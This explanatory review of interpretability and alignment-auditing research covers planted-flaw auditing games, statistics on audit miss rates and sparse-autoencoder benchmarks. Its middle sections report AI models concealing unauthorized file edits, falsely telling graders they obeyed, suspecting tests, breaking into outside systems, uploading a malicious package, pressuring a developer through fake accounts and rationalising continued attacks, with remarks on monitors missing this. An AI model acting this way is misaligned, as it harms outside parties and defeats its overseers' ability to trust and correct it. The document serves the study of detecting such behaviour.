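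Other white-box tools helped on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat on average. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations, no tool of either type improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

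Two of the behaviours show how the tools differ. One made a model sceptical of laws to regulate AI. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed towards AI governance. Two of the assisted black-box tools each raised this to 15. Another behaviour made the model give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find it, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

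A tool can also supply a good clue that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The white-box tools' poor results may therefore be partly due to a weak investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may narrow the gap.

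The scoring was generous, since an investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. A developer given ten suspected flaws, with no indication of which was real, would still have a lot of checking to do, so 58% overstates how often the tool would establish which flaw was real.

Black-box tools also did better in an earlier comparison. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret.

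When the questions asked for the secret directly, the researchers could write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The guesser was then right more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what tokens a middle layer would predict, also beat guessing from the reply alone, but by less, and almost no method worked on the secret word.

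The researchers think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. The white-box tools helped considerably on ordinary questions, where the model had to use the secret to answer. The same tools mostly didn't help when applied to the model before it was trained to have the secret, which is good evidence that they were detecting the secret and not just giving the guesser more information.

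### What a perfect record proves

Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic would like its best investigators to search a model for hidden goals before release, and that "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". The strength of that assurance depends on how often the same investigators miss flaws that exist.

Suppose they have caught every planted flaw in n independent cases. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of such a record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect record only 5% of the time:

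(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 cases, this gives 1 − 0.861, or about 14%, so investigators who succeeded in all 20 could still be missing about one flaw in seven.

| Cases without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Actual audits have covered few cases, so their error rates are uncertain. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and wrongly flagged neither of the harmless models. With so few models, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false alarm rate of up to 78%. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours could plausibly have a miss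 rate as high as about 61%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. The 56 models in *AuditBench* contain only 14 behaviours, and investigating each model 16 times does not produce 896 independent tests. A method that can detect flattery will probably do so in many of the runs on flattering models, but those successes are little evidence of whether it can detect sabotage.

A test with planted flaws covers only flaws like those planted, no matter how many trials it includes. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to hide what they were doing, so they claim only that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was sabotaging Anthropic openly. Even with 2,995 such successes, we could not estimate how often the audit would catch a model that concealed its aims.

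### Can interpretability be relied on?

Neel Nanda doubts that interpretability will ever reach the bottom row of that table. In a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He argues that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to be that reliable for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

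Nanda criticises an argument that he once accepted and that he associates with Amodei. According to this argument, a clever deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing, so only interpretability can show whether it is honest. Nanda agrees that behaviour can mislead, but he objects that people hold interpretability to a lower standard even though its problems are equally deep. Superposition makes activations hard to read, and the best tools leave errors that nobody can interpret.

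The hardest problem is proving that a model lacks something. Finding a circuit for deception would be evidence of deception, but failing to find one might only mean that the researchers had overlooked it. Nanda asks how much of a model they would have to understand before they could rule out deception, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

A commenter on Nanda's essay proposes a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. That part would have to pass a strict version of the substitution test, and would then replace the model. Another commenter replies that explanations had fallen far short of that level even for tiny parts of a model. Another worry is that many simple rules, each harmless and well understood, could combine into something nobody foresaw.

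A different reply is that overseers may only need to know whether the level of deception is high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling. That is easier to establish than a complete inventory, but it still requires a measure of deception that stays accurate as models become more capable.

Nanda himself thinks interpretability is worth having as one imperfect safeguard among several, because it can provide evidence that is not closely correlated with the evidence from behaviour. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of flaws and a white-box tool misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two methods together miss 10% of flaws (0.2 × 0.5), half as many as behavioural tests alone. But if the white-box tool misses every flaw that the behavioural tests miss, the combined rate stays at 20%.

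A white-box tool, then, is worth including only if it finds flaws that good black-box tests miss. The average scores in *AuditBench* cannot show whether this happens, because a tool with a low average might still catch the few flaws that the others miss. In the two behaviours described above, black-box tools found everything the white-box tools found, and found it more often. There is better evidence for the natural language autoencoders, because investigators who could talk to the model but lacked the autoencoders almost never found its aim. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had compared the autoencoders with the helped black-box tools that did best in *AuditBench*.

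Nanda describes his pessimism as a forecast about research by humans, and says he cannot reason well about what huge numbers of advanced AIs might discover if they worked on interpretability. He also expects the first transformative systems to be much easier to oversee than a superintelligence, so a method that would fail on a superintelligence could still prevent serious harm.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

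Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because the narrow training used to plant them can leave traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that other researchers had trained on narrow sets of examples. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference alone revealed the subject of the narrow training, and an AI investigator that used it did much better than black-box baselines.

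The researchers call the signal behind this apparent success for white-box methods "artificially strong". Realistic training includes many kinds of examples, which they say would leave weaker and more scattered traces. They therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a flaw.

In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations, and white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. After they added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones, those tools became largely ineffective on direct questions about the word.

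The method used to plant a flaw can also teach the model a description of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on text about a study of reward-model biases before it learned to exploit them, so its activations could contain the concept that the autoencoder described. A model that learned to exploit its reward model by trial and error might have no such concept. *AuditBench* supports this suspicion. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations. Black-box tools also benefit from training on documents, because asking a model to continue plain text works best when it learned its behaviour from plain text.

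Some natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers train models with planted flaws not to reveal them, whereas a model with a natural flaw may show it openly to thousands of users. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's staff used natural language autoencoders to trace one of its natural flaws to faulty training data. But the natural flaws people notice are the more visible ones, so cases like this cannot show how many others go undetected.

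### Finding a flaw without understanding it

An investigator can win an auditing game without learning anything about the model's mechanism. Searching the training data for "reward model" is enough if the data contains the right document, and the best tools in *AuditBench* work without access to the model's internals.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, but they are not mechanistic either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the module that writes the descriptions a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, and the module might add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. The team has some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model uses. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme, and added the resulting change in activation to the model, it switched to rhymes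 with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affects the output, but it doesn't explain how the model finds a rhyme.

A win in an auditing game counts for much less to someone who wants a full account of the mechanism than to researchers who judge interpretability by results.

An auditing game can come closer to testing understanding if the organisers ask investigators to predict what the model will do next. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the preference for pleasing reward models by two methods. A model trained to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones also acted on the five preferences that the researchers had left out of this training, while a model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not. An investigator who listed each model's habits might give both the same diagnosis. To predict which one would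 exploit a preference it had never practised, the investigator would have to find how the two models differ.

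## Using interpretability on released models

When Anthropic audits a model it plans to release, investigators have no known answers to check their findings against. They have to confirm anything they find in some other way, and if they find nothing, they cannot tell whether there was anything to find. This was the case when Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026.

### Explaining behaviour people had noticed

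During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined these conversations with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model strongly represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This representation appeared before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

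The team then searched the descriptions from five such conversations for language names. The language of the eventual answer appeared well before the model used it, while other foreign languages were hardly mentioned, so the autoencoder was not just naming languages at random. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

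This is the audit's best-supported finding because anyone with access to the training data can see the faulty examples without examining the model's activations. Retraining the model without those examples would further test whether they caused the behaviour.

In a second case, Anthropic's automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Judging from the transcript alone, the model could have been deliberately deceiving the user or doing something closer to a person trusting their own mental arithmetic.

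The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the arithmetic part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's. The graph does not show whether it was dishonest for the model to leave out the conflict.

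In both cases, people noticed something odd in the model's outputs and then used interpretability to explain it. Finding a problem that the outputs do not reveal is harder.

### Suspicions the model did not voice

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle when it has information that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it treats the scenario as a possible test, its score is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

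Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions indirectly, because nobody can observe what the model believed. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had another model judge whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description did. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge model on 97% of them.

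The team then varied factors that should make the model more or less suspicious. Measured awareness was higher in tests than in real use, fell when researchers made the scenarios more realistic, and changed as predicted when they steered the model's awareness of being tested. This held even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests. Anthropic puts the rate below 1% for real conversations from Claude.ai.

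Those low rates are reassuring because a single flagged description out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, independently, it would count about 40% of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

But the module that writes the descriptions is a modified copy of Opus 4.6, and it might itself infer that a scenario looks like a test. Making the scenario more realistic would then lower the score even if the original model had never represented the scenario as a test. To rule this out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the original model's behaviour changes too.

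Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a related kind of awareness. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that revealed a small reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the descriptions, so the researchers changed the word "reward" there to "penalty", converted the edit into a change in activations, and applied it at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change in activations. The edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so this is fairly good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. The setting is artificial, though, and the researchers call the model's behaviour in it brittle.

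### System cards

In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model used a macro in a script after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had not used one. A reader of the transcript could see that the line was false, but the descriptions of the model's activations also suggested that it was trying to mislead the person or program that would grade the work.

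The newsletter kenhuangus describes another case from the same card. The model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then hid the edits from the project's change history. Features associated with "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active even when the written reasoning gave no explicit sign of them. Here too, the transcript showed the action, and the internal evidence bears on whether it was a mistake or deliberate concealment. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

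The cards also estimate how often models privately suspect they are being tested. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, puts the figure for that model at about 29% of transcripts from behavioural audits. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The later figures use a stricter definition, so they do not show a rise from 29%. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the suspicion to a particular choice the model made.

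cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how the suspicion changed those choices, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the model's safety scores up or down. Anthropic has worked on this question before. As Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains, the company suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview to see whether its behaviour changed.

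### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

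Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely took these statements at face value. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Much of the evidence for this change of mind came from experiments that did not look inside the model. In one, researchers showed other instances of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, and those instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with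 the plan about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet.

Interpretability added hints about the model's state at the time. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders also included signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called it a simulation. These descriptions often contain false claims, so the 19% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for an exercise that really was simulated.

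The test on an unreleased research model, which was involved in another of the incidents, had a comparison group, but it may have been very small. Researchers asked the model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 answers it indicated that it would not, yet in 210 of those it carried on, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. The autoencoder found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that second group was only the remaining 15 answers, a tool that flagged 5% of answers at random would have flagged none of the 15 almost half the time.

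Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive and notes that when a model is writing an argument for carrying on, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text. It puts most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience of interpreting them. Yet the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. One of the company's new automated monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Developers therefore have a strong motive to improve internal evidence, which was not yet good enough to settle this case.

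Anthropic also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had detected milder forms, including the recklessness described in the Mythos 5 card. But no test had put a model in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

In a separate exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that it was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the newer models' test awareness and repeating the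 exercise.

### A goal set and retired

In February 2026, Anthropic set an alignment goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets with dates. The goal, due by October 1, was to keep its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic said it would systematically assess its models' alignment, drawing on interpretability research. It would also test its methods on intentionally misaligned models, publish the findings, and systematically review its training data.

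Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. Its note on the decision said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and featured in all recent system cards. The company had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the results, "though not as extensively as we had intended". A review of a sample of training data had found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. It said it would spend more time identifying which goals were most effective for alignment.

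Anthropic met the part of the goal about using interpretability but fell short on the part that could have shown how often its methods fail. Outsiders cannot say how far short it fell, because the original wording did not specify how many misaligned models to test or what share of them auditors had to catch.

A safeguards goal that Anthropic completed ahead of schedule had a clearer test. The company had committed to building a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperformed the people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses. In 24 comparisons with the best human submission, the automated system won 23 and tied one. An alignment goal could similarly specify a number of hidden flaws and a required detection rate. It would be harder to design, because the flaws would have to resemble ones that nobody has yet seen.

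In the roadmap, Anthropic also says it will try not to lower its goals simply because it cannot meet them. The company gave a different reason for this decision and has promised to publish more about its thinking.

### How much the safety argument depends on internal evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It puts the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings at "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The case consists of eight main claims, none of them specifically about interpretability. The claim closest to the subject is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board, and still unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. It has four supports:

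- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular training processes behind the current models
- the alignment assessment

Interpretability belongs to the last of these, alongside behavioural tests. Other claims are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. The argument could therefore still hold without the internal evidence, though it would be weaker.

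Internal evidence also helps show whether the behavioural evidence can be trusted. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and researchers can use interpretability tools to look for suspicion that a model does not express. In an earlier sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability work under the claim that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment.

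How much a clean assessment should reassure anyone depends on its miss rate. Suppose the other evidence leaves a probability p that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and the assessment misses such flaws at a rate m. If it never raises a false alarm, then

probability of a flaw after a clean result = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With p at 5%, a miss rate of 20% would lower the probability to about 1%, while a miss rate of 63% would lower it only to 3.2%. Anthropic's auditors caught all three saboteur models in their published exercise, but three cases are too few to rule out a 63% miss rate.

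Outside reviewers have not been able to supply the missing number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not rerun its interpretability analyses. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had signed a separate agreement by early September, before it published this review, to investigate the four break-ins with much wider access, including to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

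### Confirmed findings and unknown misses

Proponents can point out that interpretability has helped find a problem that no one planted as a test. Descriptions of activations led researchers to the faulty training data behind the language switching. In the arithmetic case, two quite different tools agreed. Engineers adopt a diagnostic tool when it saves them time and its leads prove correct, usually without waiting for a full theory of how it works.

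Sceptics see these results as successes that Anthropic chose to publish. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an essay on the autoencoders, argues that even a recurring theme in the descriptions needs independent validation before it counts as an audit finding. It also warns that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models could learn to satisfy the reader, which would make the tool much less useful for audits.

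The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Sceptics want a detection rate, and nobody has the full list of problems needed to calculate one. Proponents can point to a different share:

share of leads that hold up = leads confirmed / leads investigated

The published cases provide examples of confirmed leads. Anthropic could work out what share of leads are confirmed by logging every lead its auditors follow, including those that are not confirmed. A high share would justify the proponents' confidence in the tool as a source of ideas, but sceptics would still not know how many problems the tool had missed.

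Auditors could borrow a method from ecologists, who face a similar difficulty when they estimate the size of an animal population from two separate surveys. Suppose auditors find 20 problems in a model with behavioural tests and 12 with interpretability, and 8 are on both lists. Interpretability has found 8 of the 20 problems known from the tests, or 40%. If the 12 problems found with interpretability are also 40% of the total, the model has 30 problems. The two lists together contain 24, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

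The estimate of how many problems were missed is valid only if the two searches are independent. In the Opus 4.6 audit, interpretability researchers started from behaviour that others had already noticed, which makes the two lists of problems overlap more and the estimate too low. Using separate teams could avoid this, but the estimate would still be too low if some flaws are hard to find by either method.

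## Whether the tests agree with one another

Comparing two searches for flaws can show how much each misses, and comparing two scores for the same tool is a similar check. If both scores measure understanding, a tool that does well on one should do well on the other. Researchers have made this comparison mostly with sparse autoencoders, in models of up to about 9 billion parameters. They found that autoencoders can rebuild activations well and have convincing labels, yet perform worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

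In Anthropic's work on replacement models, transcoders with more features rebuilt activations more accurately but did slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions, which suggests that these two tests can disagree.

### Two hundred autoencoders, eight measures

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. They trained the autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The measures included loss recovered, label scores and how cleanly the features separate concepts.

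One of these measures looks for feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for words that start with S. Training rewards it for using few features at a time, so its features for particular words may also come to encode the first letter, and the S feature may not activate on those words. The S feature might then work on 95% of words that start with S and fail on the rest for no apparent reason. Another measure, RAVEL, tests whether researchers can edit one fact without changing others. They copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model's answer for the country Paris is in changes to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French.

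A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best of the other designs. Anyone picking an autoencoder by loss recovered would have chosen a different design, even though Matryoshka came first on five of the eight measures with the number of active features that researchers usually choose.

Karvonen and colleagues also found mixed effects when they enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 65,000. Scores for loss recovered and for labels generally improved, but absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The results depended on the model too, and one of Matryoshka's clearest advantages on Gemma did not appear on Pythia. The team advises against combining the eight measures into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

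### Against a simple classifier

A team at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders could compete with simpler methods on a task that matters outside interpretability. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They compared two kinds of classifier:

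- A linear probe multiplies every activation at one layer by a learned weight and adds up the results.
- A sparse probe does the same with only a few autoencoder features.

The team expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a feature for violence should still be useful when the wording changes, whereas a linear probe can more easily learn accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained both kinds of probe on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They scored each probe by the probability that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

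The linear probe scored above 0.99 on the unfamiliar data. Probes with a single feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

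The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Its feature for question marks separated harmless from harmful prompts suspiciously well, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate the autoencoder's contribution.

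Harmful intent might simply have been an unlucky choice of concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, with tasks as varied as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then applies it to new test data:

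gain = test score with autoencoder probes among the options − test score without them

With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. Autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage when the team made the tasks harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or different kinds of text for training and testing. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

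*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team was "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. This is a reason to be careful with any reported success that lacks a strong baseline.

The linear probe's better results show that it is more useful than autoencoders for detecting these concepts, but not that it provides more understanding. A probe finds a direction that separates two sets of examples. It doesn't explain how the model computes that direction or what the model uses it for.

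### Steering, and variables known in advance

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested two uses of the same tools: detecting a concept in text, and steering a model to write about it. They worked with two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. For steering, a judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

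steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

Prompting was the best way to steer a model, followed by further training. The best methods for detecting a concept included difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. The best methods differed between the two tasks, but autoencoders were not competitive on either.

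The concepts in *AxBench* came from existing labels for autoencoder features. If a label was wrong, strengthening the feature could push the model towards the feature's real concept and still count as a failure. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of further training that needs little compute and serves as a reference on the benchmark. They call this a partial rebuttal. Some of the earlier failure was apparently due to poor selection and labelling, not to the features. However, the improved result relied on supervision, and autoencoders appeal to researchers largely because they are supposed to find concepts without it.

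The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., *MIB*, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits and for locating variables that a model is known to compute. Its results support attribution methods, which estimate each part's influence on an output, but cast doubt on autoencoders as a way to locate known variables. Attribution graphs combine attribution with learned features, although those features come from transcoders. The benchmark can't test whether autoencoders find variables that nobody knew to look for, which is what many people most want from them.

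More recent comparisons have better controls, but most use models that are not much larger. *AuditBench* is an exception because it used a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it scores every tool on one kind of test. Anthropic's auditing experiments suggest that tests also disagree on models with planted flaws, since natural language autoencoders helped investigators even though their descriptions often contain false claims.

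### Networks that have learned nothing

A good label score should at least depend on the network having learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

1. They made copies of each model with random parameters.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the trained and the random networks.
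3. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels.

In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so its activations carried no consistent information about the text. Labels then scored close to chance, which shows the scoring method could detect an absence of structure.

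Heap and colleagues hypothesize that the structure an autoencoder finds in a random network may come from the text. Even a random network responds to the token "John" in a distinctive way, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The label "the name John" will predict that feature very well, although the network has learned nothing about names. Another hypothesis is that random networks make activations sparser than the input. Toy experiments gave some support to both.

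The experiment shows that features can have a high average label score without capturing anything the model learned, but it does not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The label score did not reflect this difference. The experiment also does not undermine loss recovered, because a random network predicts text so badly that there is no performance to preserve.

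Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They kept parts of it at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90), on using a few features to detect concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on RAVEL's editing test (0.73 against 0.72).

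These results are less damning than they look. In the version that scored best on editing, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) could still lie in a direction learned from data. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning therefore mattered, but much less than one would expect if these scores depended on finding the model's own concepts.

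### Why the scores disagree

The simplest explanation is that autoencoders are poor tools. Korznikov and colleagues tested them on artificial activations built from 3,200 features they had chosen, so the correct answer was known. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the most common ones, which is worrying for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

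In the same experiment, designs with the same reconstruction score differed about fivefold in the share of true features they recovered, so the score could not have been used to choose between them. Label scores have a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features each stand for a particular pair of words, while a small remainder reconstruct everything else. If 98,000 of 100,000 features were readable in this way, a random sample would make the autoencoder look 98% interpretable, even though the unreadable 2% did most of the reconstruction. They suggest giving more weight to features that are active more often.

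In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, one of the researchers behind *SAEBench*, audited six of its measures. Two did so badly that he recommends abandoning them. One checks whether switching off features for an irrelevant trait, such as gender, stops a classifier from using that trait to judge someone's profession. With some settings, the score fell as autoencoders received more training. On artificial data, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Matryoshka's success in *SAEBench* came partly from these two measures, although it also did well on others.

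Chanin also checked whether the measures ranked autoencoders in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for four similar ones. With so few autoencoders, both figures are rough. Noise could produce this pattern even if the measures were tracking the same quality. In general,

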